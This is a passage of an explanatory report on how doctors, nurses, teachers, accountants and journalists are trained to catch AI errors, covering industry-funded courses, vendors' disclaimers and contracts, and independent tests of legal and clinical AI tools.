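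Some doctors also find their own AI tools. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, written with the Royal College of General Practitioners, surveyed 2,108 UK GPs in 2025 and found that 28% used AI in clinical practice. More than half of those users had obtained at least some of their tools independently. A practice that trains staff only on the AI scribe it has bought will not teach them how the chatbots on their own phones fail.

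The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, wants the government to fund national training in England, with regulators and the medical royal colleges helping to specify the content. It also wants suppliers' training to emphasise the risk of hallucinations. Optum UK, a health technology company, partly funded the research.

### What the nursing surveys measure

In both nursing surveys, about half of the nurses had received some training. Incredible Health also asked about quality, and only 5% of its respondents had received formal training that prepared them well.

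The surveys differ more on use, partly because their respondents differed. Managers and advanced practice nurses made up a larger share of Carter's sample than of the national workforce. Self-reported use is also fairly unreliable here. In Carter's data, 129 nurses said they had not used generative AI for work in the past year but reported on another question that they used it for clinical tasks. Carter attributes this to the questions' different time frames.

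Incredible Health judges training largely by the time it saves. Among nurses who used AI, 24% of those with training saved more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of those without. Time saved is a poor measure of safety, because a nurse who stops checking the output also saves time. The company also counts trust as a benefit. It reports that 74% of nurses whose employers had consulted them about the choice of tools trusted the tools, compared with 38% of those never consulted. Involving nurses may well lead to better tools, but higher trust is an improvement only if the tools are reliable.

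Carter reports that nurses with supportive supervisors were more likely to use generative AI, and that one in five nurses did not know whether their workplace had a policy on it. Carter cautions that the study cannot show whether frequent use was safe or appropriate.

### Medical school

The share of US and Canadian medical schools with AI in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. The percentage does not show how many hours students spend on AI or whether any of that time covers AI's errors. The association has drafted a list of AI competencies for every stage of a medical career, but schools have so far built their teaching without a common standard.

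*AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 articles on AI teaching in US medical education. The teaching was mostly isolated workshops, lectures and short courses, many designed for image-based specialties such as radiology and ophthalmology. One three-day course taught radiology residents the fundamentals of AI, how to build an algorithm, and ethics. It raised their confidence and self-rated knowledge, at least in the short term.

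That kind of course would be of limited use to a family doctor with an AI scribe. She needs to notice when its notes omit an allergy or describe an examination that never took place, but she doesn't need to know how to build an algorithm.

The review also found that existing courses neglect automation bias and how far to trust a tool, the topics most closely tied to catching errors. McGrath and colleagues suggest teaching these topics through real cases of AI failure. They also warn teachers against outdated scepticism, because students who learn that language models merely repeat words will be poorly prepared for current systems that reason through problems and carry out tasks. One person screened the articles, and the team was looking for gaps that its own proposed curriculum could fill, so the findings are better read as an informed survey than as a precise measurement.

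Teaching is just as uneven elsewhere. *AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education*, a national study, found that AI courses were mostly optional, carried few credits and were unevenly spread across the country. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in U.S. Healthcare Professional Degree Programs* found that AI teaching in ten health professions ranged from compulsory and comprehensive to nonexistent.

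### Residency

Many American doctors first use AI on real patients during residency, the supervised clinical work they do after medical school. Mahmud, Jadotte and Lane (2026) write in *Advancing AI Competency in Graduate Medical Education* that most programmes offer at best sporadic exposure to AI, through disconnected lectures or optional workshops. Their article is a commentary, and they base their description of AI education as a patchwork on a 2025 scoping review.

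One proposal is to teach residents to question an AI tool as they would a new drug. If a hospital buys software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, residents should ask which patients the developers tested it on, how many cases it misses, and whether patients do better when doctors use it. They should also know that frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones.

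Many of the senior doctors who would teach clinicians where AI fails have had no formal AI training themselves, and McGrath and colleagues add that junior faculty may avoid teaching a subject in which their students could outpace them. Companies also often treat a tool's design and the data behind it as proprietary, so residents may get no answer even when they ask the right questions.

A common standard could come from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programmes and is separate from the ACCME. Programmes must meet its requirements to stay accredited. In September 2026 it published a proposed major revision of its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* for comment. The revision would take effect on 1 July 2028, well after today's first-year residents have started using AI tools.

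### A society's course

Doctors who have finished their training can take courses from medical societies. The Massachusetts Medical Society's *AI in Medicine* (2026) is a one-hour recorded lecture subtitled "What Every Clinician Needs to Know in 2026". Its four stated objectives are for learners to define reasoning models and agentic workflows, describe the current regulations, summarise the evidence on language models in healthcare, and explain how care might change when AI is involved alongside the doctor and patient.

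None of these objectives mentions errors or how to check for them, so a doctor could meet all four without learning to compare a scribe's note with what the patient said. The lecture may still discuss failures, particularly when it covers clinical trials, and it is one of three courses in a series. But the society says it designed the course to ground clinicians in discussions taking place in boardrooms, chief executives' offices and government. Like most of the New York bar's lecture series, the course seems to treat AI mainly as a development to follow.

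Learners must score at least 70% on a test to earn credit, which is a stricter check than attendance. The society plans to offer the recording until June 2029, when much of what clinicians needed to know in 2026 will be out of date.

The lecturer, Adam Rodman, is a Harvard physician who has led several randomised trials. He is also a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, where he works on systems for overseeing AI that talks to patients, and Google Research helps fund his work. The course page discloses both ties. Someone who designs oversight for medical AI probably knows more than most doctors about how it fails, so a ban on such ties would exclude some of the best-informed teachers. Learners still have reason to notice when a lecturer funded by the industry passes quickly over its problems.

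### What licensing bodies ask for

State medical boards license American doctors and belong to the Federation of State Medical Boards, which in 2024 adopted recommendations on AI drafted by its ethics committee. The recommendations hold doctors responsible for the care they give with AI's help and encourage them to learn about its benefits and risks. They do not bind anyone directly. State boards can discipline doctors under state law, but the federation cannot, and its recommendations include no test or compulsory course.

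The GMC has more direct power. It writes *Good medical practice*, the professional standards for UK doctors. Doctors who seriously or persistently breach them can lose their registration. The standards require doctors to work within the limits of their competence and keep their knowledge up to date. Those duties cover AI, but they are general, and a doctor could satisfy an appraiser without ever practising finding an AI error.

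The GMC has known for some time that doctors feel unprepared to use AI. In a 2023–24 Alan Turing Institute survey that the GMC supported, 32% of respondents felt they did not fully understand the risks of AI in healthcare, according to Healthcare Management's *Majority of doctors using AI are optimistic about its benefits*. Nearly 70% said they had not been trained adequately to understand their professional responsibilities when using it. The GMC then commissioned interviews with some of the doctors who used AI, described in its report *Understanding doctors' experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*.

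### Hospitals and the NHS

American doctors get more AI training from their employers than from any other source, so guidance for hospitals could reach many people. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most US hospitals, joined with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, technology companies and others, to publish guidance on the responsible use of AI. Under one of its seven elements, education and training, hospitals should train staff on the AI tools relevant to their roles and tell them where to find information about those tools and the hospital's policies.

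The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. Each hospital also decides for itself what good training is. A hospital could follow the advice on education by showing nurses how to start a recording and where to find the policy, without ever giving them a faulty note to correct.

The Joint Commission's involvement could matter more later if it made the guidance an accreditation requirement, because its inspectors already visit hospitals and could ask for evidence of training. But hospitals tend to keep records of who completed a course, and inspectors could check those more easily than they could check whether anyone can spot an error.

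Health Education England, which has since become part of NHS England, commissioned the University of Manchester to write a capability framework for AI and digital healthcare technologies. The framework, published in 2023, describes what staff in different roles should know and be able to do. Employers and educators can use it to plan courses, but staff do not have to meet it to be employed, and it has no national exam.

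GPs told the Nuffield Trust that some of the regional NHS bodies that plan care forbid all AI use, while others encourage safe use and pilots. National guidance has concentrated on AI scribes. Yet in the 2026 survey by Blease and colleagues, 28% of the GPs who used AI used it to suggest diagnoses and 27% used it for treatment options. The researchers warn that if training follows the tools the NHS buys, it will miss much of what GPs do with AI.

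### When societies and sellers work together

Some medical societies have partnered with AI companies. The American Medical Society for Sports Medicine, for example, has partnered with OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers clinicians' questions using medical literature.

Such arrangements have advantages. A specialist society knows which answers would be dangerous in its field, and a company can correct its product. The company also has information that outsiders lack, including test results and design details that Mahmud and colleagues say residents often cannot get. Without outside help, a small society may be unable to afford to produce a course like the Massachusetts one, which costs non-member physicians $90 for an hour.

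The partnership risks making the society's reputation part of the sales pitch. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians said that validation of an AI tool's safety and efficacy by a trusted entity would be important in adopting it, while few wanted AI companies to train them. A company therefore has a good deal to gain from partnering with a society that doctors trust. Busy members may mistake the partnership for validation. The society may also find it awkward to warn members about a partner's errors.

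CHAI raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Its member technology companies can influence guidance on how hospitals should monitor AI and train staff to use it. These companies also know what monitoring is feasible, and the coalition's hospitals and universities can push back. Whether that pushback is enough depends on who drafts the guidance and who can block a sentence about failure, and readers can't learn either from a list of members.

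In MDedge's *Jumpstart Your AI Learning*, physician Matthew DeCamp advises doctors to be wary of corporate-funded training that centres on one product, because of the potential conflict of interest. Such a course can easily spend far more time on the product's features than on its errors. The article also recommends courses on clinical applications over theory, which is sensible as long as those courses cover what goes wrong.

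DeCamp's advice is harder to follow when a doctor needs to know about a particular product. The three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested made different mistakes, and a general course will not teach her which ones to expect from the scribe she uses. The vendor may be the only organisation that knows, so she may have to take its course and then compare a few of the scribe's notes with her own recordings.

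## Who trains teachers, accountants and journalists on AI?

AI companies also pay other organisations to do the teaching. The largest known example for American schoolteachers is the National Academy for AI Instruction. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced it in July 2025, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic together pledging $23 million over five years. The union aims to train 400,000 educators over the same period, or about one in ten US teachers.

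### The money

According to *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025), Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million. OpenAI is giving $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources, which it describes as engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. Anthropic offered $500,000. Microsoft and OpenAI supply about 98% of the $23 million total. That total comes to $57.50 for each of 400,000 teachers, and it also has to pay for a training centre in Manhattan.

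Anthropic may end up giving more than $500,000, which an AFT spokesperson described as a first-year contribution in CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI*. But the published total had not changed by October 2026, when *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft*, a hostile account from the far-left World Socialist Web Site, gave the same split.

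The larger union, the National Education Association (NEA), has a much smaller deal. Microsoft gave it $325,000 in 2025 to develop "microcredentials", short online courses open to its 3 million members. The NEA hoped to train at least 10,000 members in the 2025–26 school year. Its education policy director, Daaiyah Bilal, told Gecker that the union was mindful of what a technology company gains by spreading information about its own products.

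### Who writes the courses

Both unions set similar terms. Educators design and lead the training, the courses include tools from several companies, and the unions own the intellectual property. As written, these terms are clearer than anything in the public descriptions of the National Center for State Courts' course for judges.

The companies are more involved in the training than those terms suggest. OpenAI gives technical support to the course developers, according to Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). *National Academy for AI Instruction*, on the AFT's lesson-sharing site Share My Lesson, describes the training as designed by "educators and AI experts together". Shortly after the launch, the general manager of Microsoft's education programme told EdTech Magazine (2025) that "we're developing" a track on AI fluency for teachers. By "we" she may have meant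 the whole partnership, so the remark doesn't prove that Microsoft wrote any of the track.

A union that owns a course can change it or keep using it after a funder leaves. But the course's developers may still rely on the funder's engineers to explain how the product fails, and few teachers could check those explanations.

### What the sessions teach

In September 2025, about 50 teachers attended a three-hour AFT workshop in San Antonio. They generated lesson plans with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two tools made for schools, and watched AI grade classwork instantly. The use of Gemini gives some support to the claim that any company's tools may be used, since Google does not fund the Academy. Gecker's report describes teachers' enthusiasm and their worries about being replaced, but does not mention any exercise in finding mistakes in the lesson plans or grades.

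*Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes a session in New York on 18 March 2026 where about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents. A photo caption calls it the Academy's first training session, although the union's New York branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), dates the first courses to September 2025. One science teacher wanted an agent to check his lessons for gaps and confusing wording. Others built agents that write letters to parents, and a special education teacher was developing agents to help create and monitor her students' individual education plans.

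A team lead from Microsoft's training programme did address hallucination, explaining that an agent is less likely to invent things if teachers narrow the information it draws on. This advice is useful for preventing errors, but an agent restricted to trusted sources can still misreport one of them, as Renfer's brief misquoted real decisions, or leave a required service out of a child's education plan. To catch such errors, the teacher would have to compare the draft with the source, and nothing in Sparks' account shows the group practising that.

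Sparks also reported experts' warning that an agent that remembers details about each family can make the teacher less likely to remember them herself. She would then be worse at checking the letters, because she would remember less to compare them with.

UFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction* lists more than 20 courses since September 2025 that count towards the hours New York teachers need to keep their certificates. The four it names cover AI basics, English learners, special education, and critical thinking when people hand mental work to machines. Teachers can also earn badges in subjects such as prompt writing, ethics and safety, and equity. UFT promises to help educators understand bias, data privacy and safeguards, but its page doesn't mention hallucination or how to check output, though the basics and critical thinking courses may well cover both.

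The page also doesn't give the number of people trained. Two sessions of about 50 are far too few to estimate a total from, especially as the Academy also teaches online. To reach its goal, the Academy would have to average 80,000 educators a year.

### The case for the partnership

The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, says that the union approached the companies and that nobody else was offering to help. Her argument is strong in a country whose federal government has urged technology companies to pay for AI education. Chalkbeat reported that nearly half of school districts surveyed had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, that high-poverty districts lagged behind, and that district leaders struggled to find outside experts. A teacher whose district offers no training may be choosing between the union's course and a company's webinar.

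Governments can pay for professionals' AI training. In June 2025, England's Department for Education published free AI training materials for schools, which it had commissioned from a school trust and a professional body for teachers.

The union also argues that the partnership gives it influence. AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) calls the partnership a "strategic necessity, not blind trust". Weingarten has said the Academy should be neither a cheerleader for AI nor a detractor, according to Share My Lesson's *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?*.

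On 1 December 2026, Weingarten's *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026) called for an immediate pause on the most advanced AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, even though all three of her funders develop advanced AI. But a union president can denounce catastrophic risk without any company losing a school contract. A better test of the funders' influence would be whether an Academy trainer shows teachers a funder's product marking a correct answer wrong.

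### The case against it

Critics mostly object to what the companies get for their money. Trevor Griffey, who teaches labour studies at UCLA, warned that companies could use such deals to market AI to students and win customers. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University asked "Who's training who?", since teachers who explain how they would use a tool are giving its maker valuable research. A Microsoft policy manager also told Chalkbeat that companies would benefit by using educators' feedback to improve their products.

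The World Socialist Web Site goes further and argues that the union is helping to tie a generation of teachers and students to Microsoft's products. Most of its evidence concerns Microsoft's wider $4 billion programme of donated software and staff training, which includes the AFT grant. The article doesn't show that Academy courses favour Copilot, and the San Antonio workshop, which used five tools, is some evidence against the charge. A workshop could still cover five products and say little about the mistakes any of them make.

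### A contract with the funders

In September 2026 the Academy signed a binding agreement with Microsoft on safety and privacy in schools. Anthropic signed in November. Companies that sign may not use student or teacher data from their educational products to train AI models, with a narrow exception for safety and security. This partly answers Day, although the companies may still use de-identified technical data to improve the products and can listen to what teachers tell them.

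*Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the agreement also requires Anthropic to tell schools and families where its products fall short. Few individual teachers could have obtained that promise. The promise's value depends on how detailed the information is, since a warning that AI "may make mistakes" could technically satisfy it. A notice from the vendor also doesn't give anyone practice at spotting errors.

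The agreement, set out in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), lasts two years unless both sides renew it. It covers products designed mainly for education and excludes general-purpose ones, even where schools use them, so a teacher who drafts worksheets in an ordinary office assistant may get none of its protections. According to Fortune (2026), districts can ask for the same terms in their own contracts, and can then cancel a contract or seek damages if the company breaks the rules.

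Vendors that cannot meet the standard are ineligible to serve the Academy, which is hard to reconcile with the union's promise to use any company's tools. The rule is a sensible way to protect children, but it could narrow the range of products in the courses, and two of the Academy's three funders have already qualified. It is unclear whether a trainer could still demonstrate a chatbot whose maker had not signed.

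### Accountancy

Accountants learn about AI from their employers, professional bodies, commercial course providers and software companies. Employers often pay for the training, but some software companies provide it free. Intuit, which sells the bookkeeping software QuickBooks and its built-in AI features, offers accountants free courses that count towards their required training hours.

In the United States, state boards license certified public accountants and typically require about 40 hours of continuing education a year. Many boards require some ethics training but let accountants choose most other subjects, so studying AI is usually optional. Since December 2024, the international ethics code for accountants has required those who intend to use the output of technology to determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. The code binds accountants only where national bodies have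 adopted it.

The best-known failure involved Deloitte, one of the largest accounting firms. Its Australian arm charged the government about A$440,000 for a review of a welfare compliance system. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. It disclosed in the corrected report that its team had used a language model, but did not publicly blame the model for the errors.

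This was consultancy work, which doesn't require an accounting licence, so the profession's education rules might not have applied to everyone who wrote the report. Audits get closer scrutiny because regulators inspect a sample of them. But the UK's Financial Reporting Council found in June 2025 that the six largest audit firms were not formally measuring how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. A firm that doesn't measure this will struggle to tell whether its training works.

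### Journalism

Journalists in the United States and the United Kingdom need no licence and have no compulsory continuing education. Italian journalists, by contrast, belong to a statutory order and must earn training credits. Outside Italy, training comes mainly from newsrooms, universities and nonprofits such as the Poynter Institute, and technology companies pay for some of it.

In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft promised up to $10 million in cash and software credits to a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. The programme paid for specialists to develop AI projects inside newsrooms. Its first five recipients included the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Chicago Sun-Times*.

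In May 2025 both newspapers carried a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books did not exist, although most of the named authors were real. A freelancer had compiled it with AI for a syndication company, and neither newsroom's staff had written or checked it. The episode is not evidence against the Lenfest programme, which was not designed to vet bought-in supplements, but it shows that training a newsroom's own staff may not reach the people who introduce errors. The freelancer said that he normally checked AI material but had failed to this time, so he already knew what a course explaining that chatbots invent books would have taught him.

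### How the professions compare

The table describes the usual position in the United States.

| Profession | Licence | Continuing education | Possible result of an AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Required | Set hours in most states; technology in a handful | Court sanctions, professional discipline, lawsuits |
| Medicine | Required | Set credits in most states | Professional discipline, lawsuits |
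| School teaching | Required in most public schools | Set hours in many states | Usually a matter for the employer |
| Accountancy | Required to sign audits | About 40 hours a year | Professional discipline, regulatory fines, lawsuits |
| Journalism | None | None | Corrections, dismissal, libel suits |

Regulators that license professionals can require a course on AI errors, but most have not. Teachers, doctors and accountants can generally renew their licences without one, much like journalists, who have no licence to renew. Law has gone furthest, but even New Jersey's required hour of technology training for lawyers need not cover AI.

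The professions differ more in who is likely to notice a mistake. An opposing lawyer is paid to read a brief with suspicion, and audit inspectors can demand the working papers. Some of a newspaper's thousands of readers will look for the book. A teacher's AI-written worksheet goes to children who are still learning the subject, and an unfair AI-assisted grade may look to a parent like an ordinary low mark.

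Teaching also has no equivalent of Charlotin's database of court decisions, so the lack of famous classroom cases is weak evidence that teachers make fewer AI errors than lawyers. The lack of famous cases also leaves the Academy's trainers with fewer real examples to teach from.

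## What do AI companies say about the limits of their own products?

The companies that sell AI tools see more of the tools' errors than any trainer does. Most admit in their contracts that the tools can be wrong, but they are less open about this in their advertising. Even in their frankest warnings, they rarely tell professionals which errors to expect.

### Advertisements, warnings and contracts

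In its app store listing, OpenEvidence promises doctors "accurate and efficient answers at the point of care" and says every answer is cited and grounded in peer-reviewed research. In 2025, it called the same product an "experimental technology demonstrator" in the footer of its website.

OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) is blunter still. Doctors accept the content "as is", with no warranty that it is accurate or complete, and they alone are responsible for evaluating it. The company caps its total liability at $100. Doctors also acknowledge that nobody has made any representations to them about the content, which is hard to reconcile with the app store listing. One clause warns that the content does not cover every precaution, side effect and interaction of a drug. That warning is useful, but few doctors are likely to look for it in the terms of use.

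The table compares OpenEvidence with Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw and CoCounsel, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The entry for OpenAI's contract relies on ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026), a copy kept by a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

| Where | Thomson Reuters | OpenEvidence | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Westlaw's AI avoids hallucinations by relying on trusted content (2023) | Accurate answers, always cited | GPT-5 is like a PhD-level expert (2025) |
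| Product information | About 90% accuracy in the company's own tests (2024) | A letter grade for the evidence behind an answer (2026) | System cards with hallucination rates on named tests |
| Courses | AI Literacy for Courts, produced jointly with NCSC | Continuing education credit | Free online academy and certificates |
| On screen | Answers can occasionally be inaccurate and need further research (2024) | "Experimental technology demonstrator" (2025) | ChatGPT can make mistakes, so check important information |
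| Contract | The customer must review the output | No warranty of accuracy; $100 liability cap | Output may be false, and the user must evaluate it |

The statements in each column don't necessarily contradict each other, since a tool can be accurate most of the time and still make mistakes. But the warnings are too general to teach much. ChatGPT shows the same reminder to someone asking for a soup recipe and to a nurse asking about a drug dose. It doesn't tell the nurse which part of the answer is most likely to be wrong or how to check it.

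OpenAI's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, are more specific. In April 2025 the company reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about public figures. But the model could not search the web during the test, so a lawyer could not use the result to estimate how often o3 would misreport a witness statement she had uploaded.

A warning can also be easy to miss because the rest of the product is reliable. EBSCO, which publishes the clinical reference work DynaMed, has long employed medical professionals to review the work's content. Its *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions* says that this review does not cover output the AI generates for a user. A doctor who trusts the DynaMed name could easily assume that somebody had checked the AI's answer too.

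Anthropic's free AI Fluency course, developed with two academics, includes lessons on the limitations of AI and on judging its output critically, and offers a certificate for completing it. OpenAI has said it will certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. *OpenEvidence*, a review by librarians Philip and Kurian (2026) of the product of that name, mentions that the product lets doctors earn continuing education credit.

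### Hallucination as somebody else's problem

Sellers of specialised tools often present hallucination as a fault of general chatbots. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025), one OpenEvidence executive linked hallucination to models that learn from sources such as Reddit. Another blamed systems that answer from "an enormous black box", which he contrasted with his company's search for evidence. The headline of AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’* contains a stronger claim than either executive made.

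Legal publishers also warn readers about other people's fake citations. In June 2023 Westlaw and Lexis both briefly published, as ordinary text, an invented case that the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* had attached to his opinion. They now put a notice above any court decision that discusses fake citations. UNC Law Library counted 797 decisions with the notice on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis by 5 June 2026. Lexis plans to label each suspected fake by type, so that a reader can tell an invented case from an invented quotation in a real one.

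Those labels could become one of the better free lessons on legal hallucination, but they concern filings by lawyers and litigants. Westlaw's notice attributes the citations to AI tools used "by a party or counsel", so a reader would not learn from it that Westlaw's own AI can make similar mistakes.

### Testing the legal research tools

Legal publishers used to make bolder claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested such claims in a 2025 article, the source of the widely quoted hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

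The researchers wrote 202 questions and settled how they would analyse the answers before they began. Some were ordinary research questions. Others depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, required only a simple fact, or contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority.

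They then read each answer and counted it as a hallucination if it stated the law incorrectly or cited a source that did not support the statement, so an answer could count even if every case it cited was real. Lexis+ AI, for instance, relied on an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated in about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of questions. GPT-4, the general model used for comparison, hallucinated in 43%. The legal tools were more reliable than GPT-4, as their sellers had claimed, but they were far from free of hallucinations.

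Both companies objected. The first version of the study tested Practical Law instead of Westlaw because the researchers didn't have access to Westlaw's AI. Thomson Reuters complained that Practical Law was the wrong product for general legal research, then provided access to Westlaw's AI, which did worse. The company also said that its customers rarely asked the kinds of questions in the study, and that its own tests on realistic questions had found about 90% accuracy.

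Thomson Reuters's objection to the questions was fair, since questions designed to expose weaknesses will probably produce more errors than a normal day's work. But outsiders could not check the 90% figure against the company's own questions. Even if that figure is right, about one answer in ten was wrong, which is more than many lawyers would expect from an on-screen warning about occasional inaccuracies.

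LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents, not that its answers would describe those documents correctly. That is a reasonable reading of the advertisement, but a busy lawyer could easily miss that the word "linked" limited the promise.

These rates describe products from 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT and three smaller legal research products. All four scored between 74% and 78% on about 200 questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The comparison didn't include Westlaw or Lexis, so it doesn't show whether their rates have changed. The lawyers' score suggests that having a lawyer check an AI's answers doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

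### Why a cited answer can still be wrong

Westlaw's AI and OpenEvidence both use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a library for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The passages give the model current material and let the user check the answer against its sources. But the search can return the wrong passages, and the model can misread or ignore the right ones.

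*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined each of these steps. Eighteen medical experts assessed two models' answers to 200 medical questions, with and without retrieval. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the top 16 passages were relevant. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually correct fell from 68% to 62%.

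When the search found no support for an essential fact, the models also included that fact less often than they had without retrieval.

Kim and colleagues tested older models and a standard search system, but no commercial products. Better searching and filtering improved the results, though two of the strongest models tested still did no better than they did without retrieval. A company with good search software may avoid most of these problems, so doctors need tests of the products they use.

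### Three tests of clinical tools

Researchers published three such tests in the summer of 2026, with conflicting results.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 from public tests and 100 from NYU doctors | 620 from OpenEvidence users and 187 from a public test | 100 consultations with specialists, plus 1,000 variants |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss, Glass Health |
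| Better performers | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. General models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did better than two clinical tools on two public tests and on 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Physicians graded the answers to those 100 questions without knowing which system had written them.

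OpenEvidence called for a retraction, as Spichak (2026) reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The company argued that the general models could have learned the answers to the public tests during training. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the NYU team was developing a clinical AI tool and OpenEvidence had refused the team's request for access to its software. The researchers said they had disclosed their interests properly and stood by the results.

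The objection about the public tests has some merit. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first version found "fundamental flaws" in the study's design and conclusions. After reviewers commented, the researchers added the 100 doctors' questions, which no model could have memorised. Two outside experts told Spichak that these questions were the most convincing part of the study.

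Three days after the article appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers, according to Palmer's *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026). The resulting study was *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written them. They preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

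On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more comparisons than it lost, by a margin equal to 24.7% of all its comparisons. Many comparisons were ties. It also came out ahead among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account, and on questions from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI created.

OpenEvidence supplied the doctors' questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. However, the researchers have no affiliation with the company. They fixed the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings so critics can check them.

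The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. General models won on questions that doctors had put to a general model, and OpenEvidence won on questions from its own users. A doctor can't tell from either result how often a tool is wrong, because the better of two answers can still contain a dangerous mistake.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated July 2026) measured harm directly. The researchers took real questions primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered the details to protect patients, and listed thousands of actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that taking a wrong action, or omitting a right one, could cause severe harm.

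The four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models, according to Palmer. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. In a separate experiment within the study, doctors wrote better treatment plans with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI.

These results favour the clinical tools, but omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across all the systems tested. Wu and colleagues caution that their automated grader was strict and often counted a step as missing when an answer only implied it. The rates therefore describe the risk of following an answer as if it were a complete plan, rather than predict injuries to patients.

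A course based on these findings would teach doctors to ask what an answer has left out. Doximity instead used the study to advertise that it had outranked OpenEvidence, although the differences between the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. OpenEvidence promoted its popularity among the doctors who could choose any tool. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, also complained about researchers who let companies ask for "re-tests", as Lazarus (2026) reported in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*.

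### Warnings inside the product

Some companies have begun to attach reliability information to individual answers. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which gives an answer a letter grade based partly on the design of the studies behind it. This could help a doctor avoid treating a small trial as conclusive. But an answer could cite excellent trials and still omit the most urgent test, and a good grade might make the doctor less likely to suspect the omission.

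Doximity asks physicians to check AI answers against their sources under a programme called PeerCheck. Palmer says it covers some answers, whereas Lazarus wrote that every answer goes through it. If journalists who cover the industry disagree, some doctors are probably unsure whether anyone has reviewed the answer they are reading.

Nadler argues that doctors can judge the tool's accuracy for themselves, because they start with questions they already know the answers to and then branch out. This is a sensible way to start, but it works less well for catching omissions on unfamiliar subjects, because the doctor doesn't know what a complete answer would contain.

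### Who gets to test

Independent testing depends heavily on the companies' cooperation. Makers of general models usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers send hundreds of questions automatically. Clinical AI companies typically don't, and OpenEvidence forbids users from searching its service with scripts or bots. The NYU researchers had to enter every question by hand.

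Wu and colleagues also began by typing in cases by hand. They then published their grading code and a sample of their cases to show they were not trying to trick anyone, and some of the companies that had held out agreed to provide access. UpToDate's Expert AI is still missing from the results. Its owner, Wolters Kluwer, says it evaluates research requests carefully and has its own validation framework.

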